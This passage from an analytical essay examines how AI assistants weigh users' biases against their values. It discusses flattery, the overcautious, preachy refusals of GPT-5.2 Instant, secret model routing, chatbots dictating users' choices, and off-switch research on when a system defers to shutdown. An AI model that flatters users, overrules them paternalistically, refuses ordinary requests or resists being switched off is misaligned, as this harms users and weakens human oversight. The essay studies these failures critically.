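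The reductions in use are direct measurements, but the 31 percent depends on the model, which assumes that people's plans, rather than what they do in the moment, reflect what they want. That assumption has some independent support here, since participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. However, they had joined through Facebook advertisements, and the researchers had guided them through setting the limits. The original *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) also found signs that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so the limits they choose may be too loose.

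People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. If these figures are roughly right, closing the platforms would cost users much more than the overuse does. The figures are for social media, and extending them to chatbots would be a guess.

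### Assistants that overrule their users

Chatbots have also been too quick to assume that something is wrong with the user. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be "overly cautious or preachy" and make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. In one example, someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the older model first assures them that they are not broken. In another, someone asks for trajectory calculations for long-distance archery and first gets a long explanation of what the model won't help with.

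The dating reply is closer to a value-as-bias error, because it treats an ordinary question as a sign of distress. The archery reply is overcautious about the risk that the user might hurt somebody, without judging whether archery is good for the user. Many complaints about refusals concern this second kind of caution, so we can't count them all as evidence of paternalism.

OpenAI's treatment of emotional conversations in September 2025 is a clearer case of paternalism. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional messages to a different model, which would handle them with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute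 distress".

Users who had chosen a particular model, and often paid for it, objected. They couldn't turn the routing system off and often couldn't tell when it had switched models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. One wrote that adults deserve to choose the model that suits their "risk tolerance". Others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, but many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*.

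Both reactions are reasonable. Someone thinking about suicide may need a more careful model, while someone who wants to talk about a parent's death with the model they are used to may know what they want. Turley's statement doesn't give the number of affected messages that came from people in danger, so we can't tell how often the system was wrong. But the system could be worth having even if it were wrong nearly every time. If failing to help someone in a crisis is a thousand times worse than giving someone else an unwanted reply, then under our earlier rule the system should switch models whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 0.1 percent.

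That calculation doesn't justify hiding the switch. A notice would have been a very small burden on OpenAI, and without one, users could reasonably feel that the company had secretly made a decision for them, which is the cost of disrespect we called D.

People don't always resist paternalism from an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes long exchanges in which the AI judged people's spending, dating, gaming and drug use and told them what they must do, without referring them back to their own values. Many had asked for its permission, and they often adopted its standards. If any gave up something they cared about, they may never have known the AI was mistaken.

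Complaints are also poor evidence that a refusal was wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is less reliable, and it advises developers not to relax their rules just because users are unhappy. Overall, the evidence on unwanted paternalism is weaker than the evidence on flattery. It consists mainly of users' complaints and a company's admissions, and there seem to be no figures comparable to Cheng and colleagues' on how often assistants override people who know what they want.

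### Attachment to an AI companion

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, some users lost access to models they had come to rely on. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that they mourned models that had served as therapists and friends. We could call this a bias towards the familiar, or we could see it as the kind of attachment to a particular existing thing that G. A. Cohen defended.

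Such attachments may be common. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI, and it says these people have formed bonds of connection and trust with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety and depression, but note it is unclear which causes which.

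A link with loneliness would be just as hard to interpret. If people with AI companions turned out to be lonelier than others, the reason might be that lonely people are more likely to look for one. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, lonely people score 8 without a companion and 7 with one, while everyone else scores 3 and doesn't want one. If all the lonely people get a companion, users will average 7 and non-users 3, even though every user is less lonely than before. Other differences between people, such as income, can also affect the comparison. In a youth survey reported by KEYT, 21 percent of young people from low-income households felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6 percent from high-income households, but those from low-income households were three times less likely than others to engage with AI.

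An experiment can separate cause from effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one that assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that some versions sought a relationship, by joking, expressing feelings and showing an interest in the user, while others were cold and formal. After a month, people with the relationship-seeking versions were no better or worse off in emotional health, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

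People with relationship-seeking versions did become attached, however. They felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. At first they found their chatbot 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than others found the formal versions, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues also sorted all the participants by whether they came to like the AI more and whether they came to want it more, using sadness when conversations ended as the measure of wanting.

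| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

The last group is the main evidence for calling the attachment a bias. Wanting something more while liking it less is a known sign of dependence, and Bernheim accepts for a similar reason that some addictive behaviour is a mistake. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, about one more person ended up in this group. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, so their early excitement wasn't giving way to a deeper bond, as it often does in a long friendship.

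On the other side, the largest group liked the AI more as well as wanting it more. Sadness at parting is normal when we care about someone, and we don't usually take it as a sign of addiction. The conversations may still have been worthwhile without improving mental health, since people value many things that don't make them healthier. Most participants hadn't sought a companion but were assigned one by the researchers, so the results may not apply to people who chose theirs and have kept it for years.

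If someone believes that an AI companion loves them and would leave if they knew it didn't, their attachment rests on a misunderstanding. Most young users don't seem to believe that companions love them. In a survey of teenagers described in Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 77 percent rejected the idea that AI companions can feel, although 56 percent thought that they can think or understand. But the AI may influence such beliefs. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

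Even if AI companions were proven to cause loneliness, using them could still reflect a person's preferences. Someone could know that late nights with a companion leave less time for friends and still think the trade-off worthwhile, just as a novelist may accept a lonelier life in order to write. To call that choice a bias, we would have to show that they had misjudged the loss or wished they could stop. We can't establish either about any particular person from a survey that only links companions with loneliness.

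### Which error gets noticed

People can recognise flattery when they are looking for it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who rated chatbots for sycophancy scored the flattering ones 2.3 standard deviations higher. Recognising flattery seems harder when it is about us and we have no reason to suspect it, as with the participants who called their flattering chatbot objective. A participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, said similarly that users can't avoid political steering "if they don't even realize it's happening". Warning people may not be enough, because *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering AI but not how much it influenced them.

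People who get a refusal or a lecture know that they asked for something else, but people who get flattery don't see the frank answer they might have had. This probably explains why users complained loudly about the switching of models, while OpenAI's trial users rated the flattering update well. That is a conjecture, since nobody in these cases compared how often each error leads to a complaint.

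The metrics that companies watch have a similar gap. Compulsive use makes visits longer, so it looks like success. Unwanted paternalism is more likely to drive people away. GPT-5.2's tone reportedly led some users to cancel their subscriptions, according to Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken*. But paternalism can also look like success, because the people in *Who's in Charge?* who kept asking an AI for permission had conversations that sometimes ran to 200 exchanges or more.

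Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because users prefer it and return to it. They measured what users said they would do, so the claim that flattery raises a company's profits is an inference. Any such effect may weaken over time. Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions overstate how much they will later like a relationship-seeking AI, while people warmed to the formal versions. A company that asked its users after a month would therefore have less reason to build a relationship-seeking chatbot, unless it cared only about whether they came back.

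Companies also have reasons to be too cautious. According to Allcott and colleagues, a landmark decision in March 2026 found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The threat of such cases gives companies a reason to discourage heavy or emotional use, including use that people value. OpenAI has moved in both directions. It released a model that flattered people in April 2025, switched emotional users to a different model that September, and the following March promised less preaching. Commercial pressure seems to favour serving people's biases overall, but it clearly doesn't rule out the opposite error of treating real preferences as mistakes.

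How quickly people notice an error affects how much harm it does. In our earlier example, overriding a value did 4 units of harm and indulging a bias did 1, which put the threshold at 80 percent. Suppose those are harms per day, and the overridden user complains and gets the problem fixed in 5 days, while the indulged user notices nothing for 80 days. The totals are then 20 and 80, and the threshold falls to 20 percent. This reverses the usual advice to leave people alone, but only if complaints lead to a fix. A company that dismisses complaints because it thinks users don't know what is good for them could override a value for as long as it would have indulged a bias.

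## What to do when it is unclear whether something is a bias or a value

An adviser who can't tell whether a tendency is a bias can often ask the person before deciding whether to correct it or leave it alone.

Suppose an assistant is 60 percent sure that its user's party habit is a bias. Indulging a bias would do the user 10 units of harm and overriding a value would do 40, so under the earlier threshold rule the assistant should be 80 percent sure before it overrides the habit. Asking the user takes time and patience, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and the answer is right nine times out of ten.

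| What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Treats the habit as a value | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Treats the habit as a bias | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Asks and follows the answer | 1 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.2 |

Asking is the best option here only if the answers are reliable enough. If they were right only 70 percent of the time, asking would cost 7.6 in total, and the assistant would do better to leave the habit alone. Even if asking cost nothing, the answer would be useless, because hearing "yes, it's a bias" would raise the assistant's confidence from 60 to 78 percent, still too low to act on. Asking is also a poor choice when little is at stake. If the two errors cost 1 and 4 instead of 10 and 40, leaving the habit alone would cost 0.6, less than the question itself.

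The calculation assumes that people recognise their biases as reliably as their values, but a bias may also distort what they say when asked about it. Someone who can't resist parties may also be good at explaining why tonight's party matters. If they defend the habit whether or not it is a bias, the assistant always leaves it alone, and the total cost is 7, one unit more than if it had never asked. Asking again doesn't help much. The majority of three independent answers, each right 90 percent of the time, would be right 97 percent of the time, but three answers distorted by the same bias are no more reliable than one.

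Asking the user may also create the preference. Bernheim thinks people weigh up what matters to them only when they have to choose. If he is right, the user may have had no view about the habit until the assistant brought it up. "Shall I help you keep your promises?" and "Shall I hide your friends' messages?" could describe the same setting and get opposite answers. The assistant could try both wordings on different days. If the answers conflict, the user has no settled view, and the assistant shouldn't treat the latest answer as one.

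### Letting the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine should ask for permission. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

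If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could either help or harm. Suppose the assistant proposes to hold back invitations, which gains the user 10 if the habit is a bias and loses them 40 if it is a value, and the chance that it is a bias is 60%. Going ahead without asking is worth −10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting an infallible user decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user allows the plan only when it helps.

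Real people make mistakes, so the robot has to compare its own uncertainty with theirs. The table shows how reliable the user has to be for waiting to be the best option when asking is free.

| How sure the assistant is that the habit is a bias | How often the user must decide correctly |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

At 80 percent, the assistant has no reason to prefer either course, so any answer better than a coin toss is useful. Above that, the surer the assistant is, the more reliable the user must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If it were certain, it would wait only for a user who never made mistakes. Not waiting for a fallible user is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

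An assistant that has mistaken a value for a bias is too sure that its correction would help, and because it thinks the user is biased, it may also expect the user to decide badly. Both beliefs give it a reason not to ask the user, so the mistake can prevent the check that would have caught it. Designers can't avoid this by making the assistant doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence supports defers more readily but does less good, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

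Their calculations for fallible people assume that mistakes are random and become rarer as more is at stake, which doesn't describe a systematic bias. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also considers people who must give something up to communicate or can't compare some of their options. It finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what those people want.

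### Instructions and inferred preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person values and then does whatever best serves those values.

If the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. It can do better only by disobeying. The less rational the person, the more the robot can eventually gain, though it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

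The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a shopping assistant scores bread only by price and fibre. The shop has a cheap loaf with little fibre, an expensive one with a lot, and one exactly halfway between them on both. Either the cheap loaf or the expensive one will score at least as well as the middle one, however the user weighs price against fibre. If the user orders the middle loaf because a friend bakes it, the assistant cannot represent that reason, so it will treat the order as a slip and bring a different loaf, which is a value-as-bias error.

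In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out features people cared about could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still did better than robots that simply obeyed, and they eventually learned to ignore those features. This supports modeling values that a person may turn out not to have. But the simulated people made only random errors, so the result doesn't show that serving a bias is harmless. If someone systematically chose the bread with the brightest wrapper, a robot whose model included wrapper brightness would learn to treat it as something the person values.

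How the robot estimates a person's values also matters. One simple method picks the values that would make the person's orders most likely, without using prior beliefs about those values. A robot using this method follows the person's first order if any values it can represent would make that order the best one. Its actions also don't depend on how random it assumes the person's mistakes to be, whereas a robot that starts with prior beliefs can make worse decisions if that assumption is wrong.

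Milli and colleagues used this to build a robot that checks for missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and records, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would have followed well below 100 percent of them, it infers that its model has left something out and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

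However, following instructions protects only what people think to ask for. A user who keeps ordering late-night taxis to parties will get them, even if they would welcome a reminder about the promise to clean.

### Giving doubtful evidence less weight

Much of the evidence that AI systems learn from comes from people they can't question, such as someone who compared two answers months ago. A developer can still give a suspect judgement less weight instead of discarding it. Horter and colleagues do this by changing β, which sets how reliably the program assumes the person chose. If D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the judgement reflects a bias, then

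β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the threshold, where β is one half, and k controls how steeply β falls on either side of it. On the larger of their two datasets, they set θ to 0.4 and k to 30.

| Estimated probability of bias | β |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 |
| 35% | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.002 |

The weights are graded in principle, but with k this high they are nearly all-or-nothing. A judgement that is as likely to be sound as biased loses nearly all its influence. A smaller k would make the weights change more gradually.

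To test the method, Horter and colleagues trained models on data in which three out of four comparisons favoured a biased answer. They then measured how often the models gave the unbiased answer to 2,900 new questions.

| Model | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with every comparison at full weight | 1.8% |
| Trained with adjusted weights | 67.6% |

The method still worked when five out of six comparisons were biased, and 53.5 percent of answers were unbiased. It didn't noticeably harm performance on a separate test of truthfulness. It judges the answer a person chose rather than how tricky the question was, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps their full influence. Judging only the questions eliminated the benefit on the smaller dataset.

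These are large gains, but they depend on how accurately the language model identifies the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds where its accuracy was close to chance, there was almost no improvement. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the model's classifications where they were consistently backwards. Labelling the Allais choices in this way would require first deciding whether Savage or Buchak was right.

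In these tests, the method succeeded by letting a quarter of the comparisons outweigh the other three quarters. We want that when the majority has made a logical error, but on a question of taste it could let a language model's opinion outweigh what most people sincerely prefer.

Lowering β for suspected bias could also make the program nearly ignore a minority's preference. Suppose 80 people prefer a short answer and 20 prefer a long one. With β at 1 for everyone, the program infers a reward difference of about 1.4 units, which correctly predicts that 80 percent will choose the short answer. If the language model rates the 20 as probably biased and β falls to 0.05 for them, the inferred difference rises to about 5 units. A program that used this difference to predict a new person's choice would predict the short answer with more than 99 percent probability.

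Minorities can be poorly served even when every comparison has full weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that a model trained on average preferences may suit some groups badly. Their example is medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. If a language model treated the experts' liking for jargon as a bias, it would discard some of the little evidence that anyone wants such answers.

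Horter and colleagues respond to the worry about paternalism by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good reply for errors in judging probability, but a weaker one for tendencies that experiments have shown to be common and have not shown to be mistakes.

### Estimating first and weighing the costs afterwards

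Even if overriding a value is much worse than indulging a bias, training a program to say "value" whenever it is in doubt would mix up how likely a tendency is to be a bias with how much caution we want. Suppose overriding a value does 40 units of harm and indulging a bias does 10, so an assistant should correct a habit only if the probability that it is a bias is above 80 percent. That threshold already accounts for the greater harm of overriding a value. If the real probability is 85 percent but a program trained to be cautious reports 70, the same reason for caution is counted twice, and the assistant leaves the habit alone. The expected harm is then 8.5, compared with 6 if the assistant had corrected it.

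*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives another reason to keep the two apart. It compares a program trained to report honest probabilities with one trained to treat some errors as worse than others. With unlimited data and capacity, both could lead to the same decisions. When these are limited, as they are in practice, weighting errors during training can weaken the incentive to learn fine distinctions.

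Suppose half of the party habits an assistant meets have a 90 percent chance of being a bias, and the other half have a 30 percent chance. An assistant that can tell them apart corrects the first half and leaves the second half alone, at an average cost of

½ × (0.1 × 40) + ½ × (0.3 × 10) = 3.5

Suppose that training with built-in costs makes the program worse at telling the two groups apart, so that its best available estimates are 70 and 50 percent. Neither reaches the 80 percent threshold, so the assistant leaves everyone alone and the average cost rises to 6. Changing the threshold later can't fix this, because the program never learned the distinction.

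Gans proves that, under certain conditions, learning honest probabilities first is at least as good for every later decision. Building in the costs must make extra information less valuable to the program during training, which some common ways of weighting errors don't guarantee. One program must also have learned strictly more than the other, rather than something different, and the person using the probabilities must apply the right threshold.

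In practice, that last condition often fails. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI but often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. When people find probabilities hard to use, a program with the costs built in can do better. But a designer could often train the program to estimate probabilities and then show users a simple recommendation based on them.

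Gans's proof concerns predictions about claims that are either true or false. If nobody knows what would make a tendency a bias, there may be no correct probability for the program to learn. His argument still gives us a reason to let users choose how cautious an assistant should be. Horter and colleagues keep the estimate of bias separate from the threshold, but they apply both during training, so users can't change the threshold afterwards.

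Gans similarly argues that RLHF works well when everyone wants the same thing and the reward model measures it well. If people want different things, it may be better to keep a model that can write many kinds of answer and choose among them for each user.

### What people want to want

People have preferences about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Stuart Armstrong proposes using these higher-level preferences to decide how much weight an AI system should give to people's other preferences. The system would first collect people's many partial and conflicting preferences and sort them by type. It would then combine ordinary preferences about the world according to their strength, and use preferences about preferences to raise or lower the weights.

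Suppose our partygoer's liking for parties has a weight of 5 and their wish for a clean house has a weight of 4. The assistant should then pass the invitation along. If they also wish they were less impulsive, and this lowers the weight on last-minute parties by 40 percent, the party's weight falls to 3 and cleaning outweighs it. For someone who is proud of being spontaneous, the weight would stay at 5. The method therefore gives different answers for two people with the same habit, a difference that their behaviour alone could not justify.

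It also handles some mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they think it would make them happy and respected, Armstrong would have the system count the wishes for happiness and respect, and steer them away from the relationship if they were wrong about what it would bring.

A preference about a preference can itself be a bias. A gay teenager whose family has taught them to be ashamed may sincerely wish to be straight. A system that always favored the higher-level wish would treat their attraction as the bias and the shame as the value. Asking what they want to want to want doesn't help if the same upbringing shaped that too. This approach also fails to correct a prejudice that someone is comfortable with, because they have no higher-level wish to be rid of it.

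Higher-level preferences can also conflict. A person may want a simple set of moral principles and also want to keep all the complexity of what they care about. A wish for simplicity is itself simple, so a system that gave it extra weight for being simple would be reasoning in a circle. Armstrong proposes starting with a fixed method for combining preferences and letting higher-level ones change it only in specified ways. Somebody has to choose that starting method, and people who would have chosen differently may reject the result.

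He has even suggested that if the system's account of someone's preferences were safe enough, we might want the system to nudge them subtly towards accepting it, since people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they really want. But that would suppress their objections, which are one of the few ways of discovering that the account is wrong.

### Errors that somebody can undo

If every method can fail, it matters who can correct the failure. The same error can be trivial or permanent depending on how an adviser makes it.

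| Error | Who might notice | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant holds back invitations that matter to its user, and tells them | The user, the same day | The user, by changing a setting |
| An assistant holds them back secretly | A friend who gets no reply | The user, once they find out, but the missed evenings are gone |
| An assistant encourages a party habit that is a bias | The user, perhaps after months, or whoever shares the house | The user, though the habit may be stronger by then |
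| A developer deletes sincere judgements that looked biased | People who never get the kind of answer they like, though they won't know why | Nobody, unless the developer kept a copy |

Either error can be the harder one to undo. A worker who puts off joining a pension can join later but can't get the lost years back. A person whose assistant declines an invitation to a friend's farewell party can't attend it later. Developers can make their own errors easier to reverse by storing an estimate of bias next to each judgement instead of deleting the judgement. They can then retrain the model if someone later shows that the judgement expressed a value.

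A correction that the user can cancel may be worth trying even when a permanent one is not. Suppose the costs in our example build up evenly over 40 weeks, so that indulging a bias costs 0.25 a week and overriding a value costs 1. The assistant holds back late invitations for one week with the user's knowledge, then asks whether to continue. The trial costs 0.4 on average, because there is a 40 percent chance that it overrides a value, and the question costs 1 as before. If a week's experience makes the user's answer right 95 percent of the time, the remaining errors cost about 1.1. The total is about 2.5, compared with 3.2 for asking at the start and 16 for a permanent correction.

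The trial could also mislead, because people tend to prefer whatever they already have, as the Californian electricity customers did. After a quiet week, the user may choose to continue simply because quiet weeks have become normal. The assistant could guard against this by starting some trials with the invitations on and others with them off. Users may also never get round to cancelling the correction, so it is safer for it to end unless they renew it.

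### What AI companies put in writing

Users can't easily object to a policy they don't know about. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that publishing how its models should behave lets people see and question the trade-offs. The Model Spec, which OpenAI has revised repeatedly since 2024, is its written account of that behaviour. Anthropic has a similar document for its model, Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company describes it as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have, and why, and says the document plays a crucial part in training.

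*Claude's constitution* is written mainly for Claude. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects the model to reason with human concepts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, describes a set of difficult prompts for testing how well models follow each principle. Explaining the reasons for a rule may help a model handle cases nobody foresaw, but separate principles are easier to test.

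That earlier version of the Model Spec also reinforced the principle that no idea is off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. This protects people's freedom to explore what they like, but the model still has to judge what would harm the user, and to do that it may need to know whether a request expresses a bias or a value.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution and promises to be open about where Claude falls short. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update went against the company's own rules. Companies therefore need to test for both errors. A test that only penalised flattery would give full marks to a model that disapproved of everything its users did.
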